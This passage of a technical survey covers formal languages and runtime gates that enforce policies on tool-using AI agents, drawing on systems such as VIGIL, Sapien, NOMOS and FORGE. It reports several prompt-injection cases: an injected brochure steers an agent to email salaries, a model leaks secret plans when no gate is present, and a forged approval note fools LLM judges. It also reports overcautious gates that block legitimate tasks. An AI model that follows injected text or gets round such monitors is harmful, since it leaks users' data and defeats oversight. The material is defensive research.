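Analysing such rules before deployment is undecidable in general, because MFOTL extends first-order logic. Feng and colleagues therefore limit how many recorded facts a counterexample may contain. Their program translates the rules into first-order formulas, grounds them for a growing number of events and passes the result to an SMT solver. It is guaranteed to find any counterexample within the limit but may miss a larger one.

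In the running example, the law forbids a data centre from reading out-of-date health information. The centre's own rules limit how soon it may read a value after collecting it, how old a value may be, and how often it may update one. The solver found that the centre could still break the law by collecting the same data again, because the time limit on updates did not cover repeated collection. Adding a rule against collecting the same data twice prevented this.

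### What the gate can prevent or cause

Whether a gate can enforce a rule also depends on which events it controls. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) distinguishes events that an enforcer can observe, events it can suppress and events it can cause. For R6, the gate only has to observe revocations and suppress emails. It could not enforce the rule "no administrator revokes access during office hours", because it can't suppress revocations.

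An enforcer that can cause events can also enforce rules with deadlines. Suppose the firm requires a receipt within a day of every payment. An enforcer that only blocks actions can't stop the day from ending, but one that can send the receipt itself can enforce the rule. A tool called WhyEnf takes an MFOTL formula and a list of what the enforcer controls, and checks whether the formula belongs to a fragment it can enforce. It can also check whether the formula is transparently enforceable, meaning that the enforcer intervenes only when the rule would otherwise be broken.

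Hublet and colleagues applied this to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They converted 966 formulas from DAPRECO, an existing formal version of the law, into MFOTL. Article 7(1) requires anyone who processes personal data based on consent to be able to demonstrate that consent. The converted formula applied only if the person gave consent at the same moment as the processing, which would almost never happen because consent normally comes earlier. Adding a "once" operator before the consent fixed this, and WhyEnf confirmed that the corrected rule was transparently enforceable if the enforcer could suppress processing.

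Legal experts had reviewed the original version of this article but missed the error. Hublet and colleagues suggest this was partly because the notation made time hard to follow. The new formula is enforceable, but no lawyers took part in the correction, so it still needs a legal check.

### Checking what an incomplete log can settle

A log may lack facts that a rule depends on, either because nobody recorded them or because they concern the future. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) treats each such fact as unknown rather than false. Its algorithm, reduce, checks the parts of a rule that can be decided from the log and returns the rest as a residual rule. When the log grows, the algorithm runs again on the residual rule.

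One example is a rule that an organisation must answer a person's request for their own records as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Suppose Alice requests her medical record on day 3.

1. The first run finds her request. It returns the obligation to answer her by day 33, together with the original rule for all other requests.
2. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends Alice a message. The second run finds that he has the right role and met the deadline.
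3. The algorithm can't tell whether the message contains her medical record, or whether it would have been feasible to answer sooner. It leaves these questions in the residual rule for a person to decide. It also leaves open the possibility that another message sent by day 33 will satisfy the request.

The rule covers infinitely many possible messages, so the algorithm can't try them one by one. Garg and colleagues therefore require each quantifier to carry a condition whose solutions a program can find in the log. For example, "for every message" becomes "for every message that somebody sent". A quick check of the rule's form ensures that the list of solutions is always finite.

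Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always halts, that the residual rule has the same truth value as the original in every extension of the log, and that the residual contains no fact the log has already settled. Like XACML, the algorithm does not reason by cases, so a rule can stay in the residual even if it holds whether the missing facts are true or false.

They also estimated how much of HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, a program could check this way. Of the 84 clauses about transmitting information, it could check 17 completely and at least 80 percent of the conditions in another 24. The rest depend more heavily on human judgement, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious.

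The method is meant for audits after the event, where a partial answer is useful, but a gate must decide before the action takes effect. Garg and colleagues note that the algorithm can run at each event if the rules involve neither judgement nor future obligations and the log of the past is complete. R6 involves neither, and the log it needs is complete if the gate receives every revocation.

### A gate with registers and counters

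The gate must remember amounts to check R5. Ray models the gate as a register automaton, a machine with a finite number of control states and a fixed number of registers that each hold one piece of data, such as a name. Ray adds counters, including a separate set for each key, which can be a recipient or a recipient with a date. Each action moves the machine to a new state and may update its memory. If the new state is "bad", the gate blocks the action and leaves the memory as it was.

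R6 needs two ordinary states, "active" and "revoked". A revocation moves the machine from "active" to "revoked", and an attempt to send anything while it is in "revoked" moves it to the bad state.

For R5, the gate keeps one counter per recipient and day, starting at 0. It allows a payment if the counter plus the new amount is at most 500. On one day, the agent proposes four payments to Kline:

| Proposed payment | Total if allowed | Decision | Stored total |
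|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | allow | 200 |
| 250 | 450 | allow | 450 |
| 100 | 550 | block | 450 |
| 50 | 500 | allow | 500 |

The next day has a new key, so the counter starts at 0 and nothing has to be reset. A trusted clock has to supply the date, because an agent that could choose the date could avoid the cap. The firm must also make sure that Kline doesn't appear under two names, because each name would get its own cap.

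Ray's first theorem states that a gate of this kind can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and a machine of the same kind can recognise which finite sequences contain no bad prefix. The "if" direction is simple, because the gate can run that machine and refuse any step into a bad state. The machine may consult outside judgements, such as whether an email contains personal data, but the theorem assumes that they are correct. Ray separately measured how often language models get these judgements wrong.

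### Can a rule ever block anything?

Someone writing a rule may want to know whether it can ever apply. Ray proved that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether a counter is zero.

The proof uses Minsky machines, which are very simple computers with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can

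- add 1 to a counter and go to another instruction,
- test a counter, going to one instruction if it is zero and otherwise subtracting 1 and going to another, or
- halt.

Ray turns any Minsky machine into a rule about two actions, tick and safe. The gate's memory holds the number of the current instruction and the values of the machine's two counters. Each tick carries out one instruction, and the rule forbids a tick that would reach the halt instruction. Choosing safe ends the simulation, and the rule then permits every action. The rule can therefore block an action if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide for every Minsky machine whether it will halt, so no algorithm can decide for every such rule whether it can block an action.

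As with first-order evaluation, the gate can still apply the rule easily, because each tick takes only one instruction.

R5 avoids the problem because its counters never go down. Ray defines a fragment for rules like it, with these restrictions:

- Counters only increase.
- A test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number.
- A rule about one recipient reads and updates only that recipient's memory.
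- Separate components of the rule set, such as a revocation flag and the recipients' totals, can't refer to one another.

In this fragment, deciding whether the rules can ever block anything is in PSPACE. Two simplifications make the search finite. First, the analyser records every total above the cap of 500 as 501, because a total that passes the cap can never come back down. This leaves only 502 values, from 0 to 501. Second, the analyser checks only one key, which is one recipient on one day. Recipients and days do not affect one another, so if any sequence of payments breaks R5, its payments to one recipient on one day break it too.

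For R5 the search ends at once, because a single payment of 501 exceeds the cap. In general, the number of combinations can be exponential in the length of the rules. The cap of 500 takes only nine binary digits to write but produces 502 values, and with several counters, the numbers of possible values multiply. The search stays within PSPACE because it only has to store the current combination.

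Realistic rules can easily fall outside the fragment. If Kline returns 100, the firm may want to subtract it from the day's total, but counters can't decrease. The firm could count refunds separately and require that payments minus refunds stay under 500, but that means comparing two counters, which Ray points out can give increasing counters the full power of decreasing ones. A rule that lowers every recipient's cap to 100 after an administrator's warning also falls outside, because it combines a general flag with individual totals. The gate can still enforce both rules, but Ray's theorem no longer guarantees that an analyser can predict whether they will block anything.

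### VIGIL: checking the recorded run with a solver

A gate can store the whole run and recheck it before each action, which avoids designing a separate memory for each rule. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records each tool call as an event with an action type, named arguments, a status and an output. Its rules take six temporal forms. The first forbids an event, and the second allows an event only after some earlier one. The third requires a later response, and the fourth requires that response within a fixed number of events. The fifth checks the final state of the run. The sixth forbids an event after a trigger until something resolves the trigger.

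A variable can link two events. To require that an earlier approval concern the same payment, the firm could write

prec(pay with id = x, approve with id = x).

Suppose payment p16 was approved (event 1), the agent then read a file (event 2), and it now proposes to pay p17 (event 3). VIGIL replaces "some earlier event" with the two earlier events, so the condition for event 3 becomes "event 1 approved p17 or event 2 approved p17". Both parts are false, so the solver reports a contradiction and identifies event 3 as the cause. The gate then blocks the payment.

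Each rule becomes one SMT query without quantifiers. VIGIL treats the record as complete, so the query only has to be evaluated against it, although the solver also identifies the event that broke the rule. Rules that require a later response can't block anything in advance, and VIGIL checks them when the run ends.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs, of which 72 violated written instructions for the tools. VIGIL caught 69 of these and raised 8 false alarms. AgentSpec and Progent, two gates that check each call separately, caught 34 and 40. A language model given the whole run caught 48, with 5 false alarms. VIGIL's advantage almost disappeared on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where the violation is usually visible in a single call.

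The remaining errors arose outside the temporal logic. In one missed case, a script created an archive and deleted the original file, but the log showed only that the agent had run the script. In one false alarm, the language model that translated the instructions into rules had left out the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk calendar changes. On average, translation took 4.05 of VIGIL's 4.38 seconds per run, and the solver took 0.27.

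### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also translates temporal rules into first-order logic and uses an SMT solver. Its system, Agent-C, checks a tool call while the language model is still producing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and makes the model choose differently, sometimes changing only one argument. This requires access to the probabilities of all the model's possible next words. Commercial providers don't supply these, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and asks for another.

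Agent-C's rules can also query the current state of the tools. One rule for an online shop allows the agent to read an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer it found owns the order. Another allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. The history of tool calls may not show how the customer paid, so Agent-C queries the shop's database.

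On simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent with GPT-5. The design guarantees full compliance with the rules as written. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent with GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also complied with the policy, so the gate raises this score whenever it blocks a violation and the agent's second attempt succeeds.

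### Sapien: describing what a task permits

VIGIL lists what an agent must not do, whereas Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the sequences of calls that a task permits, and block everything else. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for the user's request. It sees only that request and the descriptions of the tools, so an attacker's email can't influence it. If the user asks the office agent to pay Kline's invoice, the policy could be

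```
read_invoices@inv . pay(recipient="kline", amount=PREDICATE(matches_invoice))
```

The dot means "followed by", and @inv saves the result of the first call. The predicate is a Python function that checks whether the proposed amount appears in that result. The agent can't pay before reading the invoices, pay anyone else or pay twice.

This notation extends regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. It has operators for choice, repetition and interleaving the steps of subtasks. If the user says "do the tasks on my list", the policy can contain a gap, which Sapien fills with a new policy once the agent has read the list.

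Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton and tracks every position the agent could have reached, together with the saved results. Suppose the agent has to forward one email and reply to another, and each subtask starts with a search. The first search could belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. When the agent forwards an email that fits only one of them, Sapien discards the other.

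Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies against an attacker who fully controls the agent and can fool any language model that reads untrusted text. They checked whether a policy still allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks, compared with 83 to 87 percent for a simple list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that misuse the tools the task needs, the policies ruled out 65 percent and the list 32 percent. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

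The agents completed nearly as many tasks with a policy as without one, at most five fewer out of 97 on AgentDojo. The main drawback was that tasks took longer. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, and writing the policy took 148 seconds per task.

### R5 and R6 in the three systems

R6 raises a practical problem because administrators revoke access, and these systems mainly record what the agent does. VIGIL's "until" form fits R6 exactly, with the revocation as the trigger and the restoration of access as its resolution, but other software would have to add both events to the log. Agent-C could query the access system to check whether the agent's permission is still valid. A Sapien expression describes only the agent's own calls, so the simplest solution there is a separate flag that the gate checks first.

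VIGIL's language has no arithmetic, so it can't express R5. In Agent-C, the payment system could keep the day's totals and check whether a proposed payment would exceed the cap. The rule would then need only one query, but the firm would have to trust the payment system's arithmetic. Sapien saves the results of a repeated call in a list, and a Python predicate could add up the payments in that list. But each policy covers a single task, so an agent could pay Kline 400 in each of two tasks on the same day without exceeding the cap in either.

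The systems also differ in how the work grows with the length of the history. Ray's gate keeps only the totals, in a sorted index. It finds one total among a million in about 20 comparisons, however many payments each total includes. VIGIL's formula for an "only after" rule compares each event with all earlier ones, which makes 4,950 pairs for 100 events and 499,500 for 1,000. A rule in the "until" form concerns three events, so its formula can grow with the cube of the history's length. Agent-C also checks the recorded run, but its solver keeps results from earlier steps instead of starting again for each call.

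Ambiguity affects Sapien's checking time more than the length of the action sequence does. If ten interleaved subtasks all start with the same kind of search, then after ten searches there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match searches to subtasks. The benchmarks contained nothing like this, and checks that did not call a language model took less than a millisecond. Because Sapien's predicates are written in Python, they are not guaranteed to halt, so the gate needs a time limit. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide in general whether two Sapien policies permit the same sequences.

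## Can the rules that agents are given be written in these languages?

The six office rules are invented, so they can't show whether real policies fit the languages described so far. Researchers have examined real policies from libraries, government and a university, and the results are mostly encouraging. The harder problems are conditions that can't be checked against any record and mistakes in translating the written policy.

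### What surveys of real policies found

Halpern and Weissman report that universal formulas can express every policy they collected from libraries and government databases. A universal formula has only "for every" quantifiers, all at the front. Universal formulas can also express policies in XrML and ODRL, two languages for stating what people may do with digital content.

Some of these policies seem to need "there is". One is the earlier rule that lets anyone accompanied by a librarian enter the stacks:

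∀x (∃y (Librarian(y) ∧ Accompanies(y,x)) → MayEnter(x)).

The existential quantifier disappears in three steps.

1. A → B means ¬A ∨ B, so the part after ∀x becomes ¬∃y (Librarian(y) ∧ Accompanies(y,x)) ∨ MayEnter(x).
2. "There is no such y" means "every y fails to be one", so ¬∃y becomes ∀y ¬.
3. MayEnter(x) does not mention y, so ∀y can move to the front.

The result is

∀x∀y ((Librarian(y) ∧ Accompanies(y,x)) → MayEnter(x)).

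This works because "there is" stands in the condition, to the left of the arrow, and not in the conclusion as in R2.

A "for every" in the condition has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent may publish a report if every author has approved it:

∀d (∀a (Author(a,d) → Approved(a,d)) → MayPublish(d)).

∀a becomes ∃a when it is moved to the front, so the quantifiers are in the order ∀∃. This puts the rule outside the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, although the rule is guarded. Facts about the world can also have this order. Halpern and Weissman give the example "at all times, there is a senior staff member who is on call".

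In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) examined whether any policy rules at one university, the Asian Institute of Technology, need higher-order logic, which quantifies over properties and sets as well as objects. They extracted 443 rules from five documents and had a program search them for six patterns, including quantification over predicates, recursive definitions and rules about other rules. The program found none of the six.

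A language model turned 351 of the rules into formulas but failed on the other 92, mostly long sentences, bulleted lists and rules with several clauses. The program could therefore search only the English text of those 92. The first author read them and judged that first-order logic could express them all.

Kaewsawee and colleagues found zero cases in 443, from which they calculate with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.67 percent of such rules need higher-order logic. This estimate is valid only if the audit would have caught every rule that needs it. But the audit's pattern search could find only the wordings its author anticipated, and the system's designer alone judged the difficult cases. Kaewsawee and colleagues describe the result as a finding about these documents, not a proof about institutional policies in general.

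The formulas can also leave out the difficult part of a rule. "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester" became

∀x (Student(x) → O(payFee(x))),

where O means "it is obligatory that". The deadline is missing. Almost any rule fits first-order logic if one predicate can stand for its hardest condition. Even R5 could be written as ∀p (MayPay(p) → UnderCap(p)), but some other program would then have to add up the payments.

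### Are these rules in a decidable fragment?

A rule can be written in first-order logic without belonging to a decidable fragment, so the university audit doesn't show that an algorithm could analyse the rules. Kaewsawee and colleagues did not test this. Their formulas also contain operators such as O, and results about plain first-order logic don't automatically apply to formulas with such operators.

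The next stage of their system gives some indication. Fixed templates turn each formula into SHACL, a standard language for checking data stored as a graph. "Students must register before classes begin" becomes the requirement that every student have at least one registration link:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y RegisterBefore(x,y)).

A prohibition becomes the requirement that no such link exists. Both forms are guarded and use two variables, so satisfiability is decidable for any set of them. This applies to the simplified rules, but not necessarily to the original sentences.

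Halpern and Weissman's policies are more direct evidence, since all of them could be made to fit Lithium. Many of them use functions, such as enter in enter(stacks), and functions can make universal formulas undecidable. But enter maps a place to an action, and if no function maps an action back to a place, grounding produces only finitely many expressions. Such rules are therefore decidable if the language has sorts, even without Lithium's other restrictions.

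### Totals, exceptions and duties

R5 needs a counter, and an average needs two. If the firm wants its average refund to stay at or below 50, the gate can store the total and the number of refunds and check that

total ≤ 50 × number.

Evaluating this is easy, but it compares two counters, so the rule falls outside the fragment for which Ray proved that analysis is decidable.

The firm must also decide when the average has to comply. Suppose one customer is owed 80 and another 20. If the agent pays 20 first, the average is 20 and then 50, and the gate allows both refunds. If it tries to pay 80 first, the gate blocks the payment, although the second refund would have brought the average down to 50. A rule about the average at the end of the month would accept either order, but later refunds are still unknown when the gate checks each payment.

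Exceptions cause a different problem. In first-order logic, adding a statement never cancels a conclusion, whereas an exception is meant to do exactly that. If the firm lets its director release secret files, it has to put the exception inside R1:

∀f∀r ((Secret(f) ∧ External(r) ∧ ¬Released(f)) → ¬MaySend(f,r)).

The rule is still universal, but the prohibition now follows only if the gate can establish that the director has not released the file. The firm therefore has to treat any unrecorded release as not having happened. Datalog can do this with "not Released(f)". In Cedar, a prohibition overrides every permission, so the exception has to go into the prohibition's "unless" clause. Whoever adds an exception must find and edit every prohibition it affects.

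Defeasible logics avoid these edits by letting one rule override another. Kaewsawee and colleagues found 12 override relations in the university's policies, in rules such as "the Registrar may waive the prerequisite in cases of documented hardship". Their system records which rule overrides which, but they leave reasoning about the overrides to future work.

Most of the 443 university rules are obligations (308), while 75 are permissions and 60 are prohibitions. A gate that only blocks actions can't enforce an obligation such as "answer every complaint", but it can enforce one that must be met before another action is allowed. For example, an airline policy in a test by Yu and colleagues requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking, and their gate blocks the change until the customer has confirmed. Kaewsawee and colleagues don't report how many of the 308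 obligations have this form.

### Conditions that need judgement

R1 is easy to write, but a person or program has to decide which files are secret. If the firm replaces Secret(f) with "f contains personal data", the condition becomes a semantic predicate, whose truth depends on what the text means. A gate can use a language model to evaluate it, but the model may be wrong.

Ray measured how well 23 models judge such questions, using 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Each model rated how likely each instruction was to violate a policy. A model's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless instruction, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models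 did not reliably do better.

A gate that uses such scores needs a threshold above which it blocks. Ray used half of the violations to set the threshold and the other half to test it. With a target of missing at most 10 percent of violations, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed about 1 percent but blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions. With a target of 5 percent, every judge had to block everything. We can learn little about the judges from the 5 percent result, because the method needs at least 19 violations to set a threshold for that target without blocking everything, and half of the 35 violations is fewer than 19.

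The test was also unusually hard because the judges saw no context. "Send this file to Kline" can be a proper request from the user or an attack hidden in a web page, and the judges couldn't tell which from the words alone. Ray therefore built 123 pairs of identical tool calls in which only the source of the instruction differed. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 116 pairs, both calls as equally risky in six, and the authorized call as riskier in one. A model with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in only 15 pairs and both calls as equally risky in the other 108.

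Context can also mislead a judge. Ray added a short note to the 35 violations claiming that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations that eight of the 11 judges missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The results for the other three, including Claude Opus 4.5, were inconclusive. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but a gate that relies on a judge will still be wrong when the judge is.

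Logic can't correct those errors, just as it can't correct a wrong label. If the judge classifies the payroll file as containing no personal data, the gate validly derives that R1 does not apply, and the file goes to Kline. If the judge misses one sensitive file in ten, the gate lets through about one in ten of the sensitive files the agent tries to send.

A firm can avoid some of these judgements by writing rules that can be checked against its records. Yu and colleagues did this for the attacks in AgentDojo. Their gate's main banking rule allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's transaction history, so the gate does not have to judge whether an instruction is malicious. Without the gate, 46.5 percent of attacks on the banking agent succeeded, and with it none of 288 did. In eight cases, however, the agent made an injected payment to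 somebody already in the history, which the rule allows.

The substitute can also block legitimate work. In AgentDojo's tests with the messaging service Slack, a similar rule stopped all the attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. Many of those tasks require the agent to use a link or channel that it found by reading messages, and the rule blocks these along with any that an attacker supplied.

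### How accurately do language models translate policies?

Most policies exist only in ordinary language, and turning them into rules by hand is slow. Language models can translate them, but a formula with correct syntax can still have the wrong meaning. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) describes a method that builds each formula from a tree of its parts. Across twelve models with up to 27 billion parameters, the syntax was almost always correct. The formulas' semantic accuracy was an average of 30 percent higher than with the strongest earlier method.

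In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), reasoning models scored between 86.4 and 93.7 percent on a test of semantic equivalence, and other models scored between 15.4 and 45.8 percent. But when the models had to rebuild a policy from their own explanation of it, even the reasoning models often produced a policy that differed from the original, so describing a formal policy is apparently easier for them than writing one.

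Generated rule sets can also be incomplete. Yu and colleagues cite results for AgentSpec in which a language model wrote rules for robots and other agents that act in physical settings. The rules had a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent, so few of their alarms were false, but they missed about three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

In Kaewsawee and colleagues' tests, the small model Mistral 7B correctly classified 86.9 percent of the university rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, but it misclassified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. On 200 lease clauses, it missed nearly all the permissions, because leases use phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to" and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation.

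The other mistake is inventing names. If the firm's records use "Secret" and the model writes "Confidential", the rule never matches anything. On 15 rules from the GDPR, the model used the official name for a property only once. When it had to choose from a list of official names, it got 11 right.

Some companies already use such translations to check what chatbots tell customers. Amazon offers this as Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with rules extracted from the documents of the company using it. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) reports that a smaller model trained on a large model's translations can do similar work more accurately than large models prompted directly, at a fifth to a twentieth of the running cost.

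### NOMOS: checking that translated rules can work

Yu and colleagues' compiler, NOMOS, restricts what the language model can write. People first prepare a list of conditions, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and a small program to evaluate each one. They needed 34 conditions for three customer-service domains. For each sentence of the policy, the model chooses a condition from the list and the tools to block when that condition holds. In an earlier version, where the model wrote rules freely, some rules were reversed and blocked what the policy allowed. With the fixed list, these reversals disappeared.

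The compiler asks the model five times and keeps the rules that most of the answers contain. Before the vote, a program without any language model compares each proposed rule with the descriptions of the tools. It looks for several kinds of defect:

- A rule can block the tool that would satisfy it. "Authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that authenticate users.
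- A rule can demand confirmation for harmless actions. One airline rule would have made the agent ask for approval before looking up a flight.
- A condition can depend on information that the tool call does not contain.
- A condition can be impossible to satisfy. The airline agent has no tool for authentication, so a rule requiring it would block the agent forever.
- A rule can apply to all tools when the policy means only a few.

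The program found such defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 proposed retail rules, counting repeats across the five answers. It repaired some and rejected the rest. Merging duplicates then left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked. A more powerful commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

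A rule can pass these checks and still not mean what the policy means. A telecom company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a rule against requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues catch such errors by testing the rules on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent completed its task. The same condition was also used to ban reactivating a phone line, but it would have refused none of 44 reactivation calls, so only the payment rule needed repair.

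Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand to count violations among the calls that change data. With the compiled gate, the violation rate fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but its task completion rate rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent. The shop agent's completion rate fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent. Neither difference in completion rate was statistically significant.

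Most of the remaining violations involved clauses that the compiler had missed or had not applied to every relevant tool. The compiler proposed rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy. A missed clause produces no error message, so the firm would have to compare the compiled rules with the policy to find it.

### QuadSentinel: logic with a model as referee

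Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, use GPT-4o to translate a policy into true-or-false predicates and propositional rules. "Do not publish sensitive info" becomes

¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content).

Before each message or action, a smaller model decides which predicates are true. The system then checks the sequent Γ ⊢ ψ, that is, whether the facts in Γ entail the requirement ψ. If both predicates are true, the requirement fails.

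Propositional rules are decidable, but they have no variables. R1 uses the variable f to link the secret file with the file being sent. With a propositional rule, the model has to make that link when it decides whether sensitive_info applies to the content being published, so more of the rule's meaning depends on the model's judgement.

A failed check doesn't always block the action, because another model acts as referee and can overrule the result. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of information about dark-net markets. The first model wrongly marks this as illegal activity, and the referee allows the search. In another, the policy forbids deleting "critical system files". The first model marks a temporary log file as critical, and the referee allows the deletion. An expert later replaces the vague condition with one about the file's folder, which a program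 can check without a model.

Expert review of the translated rules before use is optional, and Yang and colleagues report no error rate for the translation. They measured only the whole system, which blocked 85.2 percent of the harmful cases and 2.3 percent of the harmless ones on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks for agents. In this system, a stronger model reviews every proposed refusal. Without that review, the system blocked all the harmful cases but also 34.1 percent of the harmless ones.

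### When a policy has more than one reading

Even a perfect translator has to choose between readings of an ambiguous sentence. "Somebody approves every payment", for example, can mean that each payment has an approver (∀p∃a, as in R2) or, more strictly, that one person approves them all (∃a∀p). *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker that derives formulas from a sentence's grammar, without using a language model or choosing between such readings. It then uses the solver Z3 to test whether a language model's formula for the sentence is equivalent to one of them.

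Like comparing two rule sets, this test is a satisfiability problem. If both formulas are universal and have no function symbols, the problem is in the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, so a solver can always decide it in principle. If the formulas contain ∀∃, as R2 does, the solver may never finish.

An ambiguity in a policy can change the measured violation rate considerably. The airline policy requires the customer to say "yes" before the agent changes a booking, but it doesn't state whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. Yu and colleagues required a separate confirmation for each change, which gives a violation rate of 66.3 percent without the gate. If one "yes" covers them all, the rate is 36.8 percent. They also used another language model to check a sample of 159 calls, and its results differed from those of their hand-written rules on 77. Based on the records, the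 model was wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules were wrong in three. Another 43 depended on how one reads the policy, and one remained unresolved.

Two translations can also agree and both be wrong. The airline policy states that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but it lets customers with these tickets change cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiler applied the ban to the tool that changes both flights and cabins, so the gate refused permitted upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it only when they compared the gate's refusals with the verdicts of a model given the whole policy.

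## What happens when agents run under such checks?

Even correct rules can make an agent useless if they block calls it needs for its tasks. Researchers test how often this happens by running agents on the same tasks with and without a gate. Palumbo and colleagues did this with FORGE, their Datalog gate. With the gate, agents completed slightly more customer-service tasks, but a quarter fewer tasks in a test of defences against prompt injection.

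### How FORGE traces influence

R1 compares a file's label with a recipient. It can't catch an agent that reads the payroll file and types the salaries into an email, because the email has no secret file attached. FORGE can catch this because it builds an event graph, which records every message, tool call and tool result as an event and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it.

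Suppose Ana asks the office agent to summarise a supplier's brochure and email the summary to Kline, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the brochure.

1. The agent opens the brochure.
2. The file system returns the text, which is untrusted.
3. The agent opens the payroll file.
4. The file system returns the salaries, which are secret.
5. The agent proposes an email to Kline.

Palumbo and colleagues give five rules for such a case, here with slightly shorter names:

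Tainted(e) ← Untrusted(e)
Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e,d), Tainted(d)
HasSecret(e) ← Sensitive(e)
HasSecret(e) ← DependsOn(e,d), HasSecret(d)
Deny(e) ← ExternalSend(e), Tainted(e), HasSecret(e)

The records contain Untrusted(2) and Sensitive(4), and each event depends on the one before it. The second rule therefore marks events 3, 4 and 5 as tainted, and the fourth passes the secret label from event 4 to event 5. The proposed email has both labels and is addressed to an outsider, so the last rule denies it. FORGE uses deny-overrides decisions, so the email stays blocked even if another rule lets the agent write to clients.

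The last rule blocks the agent from sending secrets only when untrusted text has influenced the action. To enforce R1 fully, the firm would drop the condition Tainted(e). The agent could then send nothing to outsiders, including the menu, after reading the payroll file. This is because FORGE can't detect which parts of its context a model used, so it treats each reply as dependent on every message the model was given.

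Checking a graph still allows more actions than checking a plain log would. If a second agent reads the payroll file and never communicates with the first, the graph has no path from the salaries to the first agent's email. A log shows only that somebody opened the payroll file earlier, so a check that used the log would block the email.

In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini received written instructions not to leak data, along with injected text containing an instruction to send secret plans to an outsider. It sent the plans in all five trials. Under FORGE, it never sent them, either with the rules above or with rules based on security clearances, and it still completed a harmless email task every time.

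### Complete mediation and faithful observation

FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs if every relevant action passes through the gate and the recorded facts are correct. Palumbo and colleagues call these conditions complete mediation and faithful observation.

For complete mediation, FORGE wraps the functions that several common agent frameworks use to call tools. It also wraps two libraries for web requests, in case a tool contacts the internet by itself. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses these wrappers, so the gate does not check that connection.

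For faithful observation, FORGE verifies credentials itself, so the agent can't pose as Ana. It also waits to decide until the Datalog engine has received every event that leads to the proposed action. This can fail if a tool starts several tasks at once and they exchange messages that FORGE hasn't yet recorded.

Surplus links are safe under rules that look for a bad influence, but not under rules that look for a good one. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' deployments, for example, a coding agent may publish its code only if every edit leads to a security scan that passed. A false link from an edit to a scan would make an unscanned edit count as scanned. Palumbo and colleagues nevertheless consider surplus links safe, because they assume that these can only cause more blocking, whereas a missing link hides an influence.

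The same deployment shows how FORGE could handle R5. One rule adds up the sizes of all edits not yet scanned and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000 lines. The firm could add up the day's payments to each recipient in the same way, if the recorded facts include each payment's amount and date.

### Customer service: a second chance after a mistake

Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, making 1,968 trials in each condition. The models had the company's written policy in both conditions.

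| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: average success | 74.7% | 81.5% |
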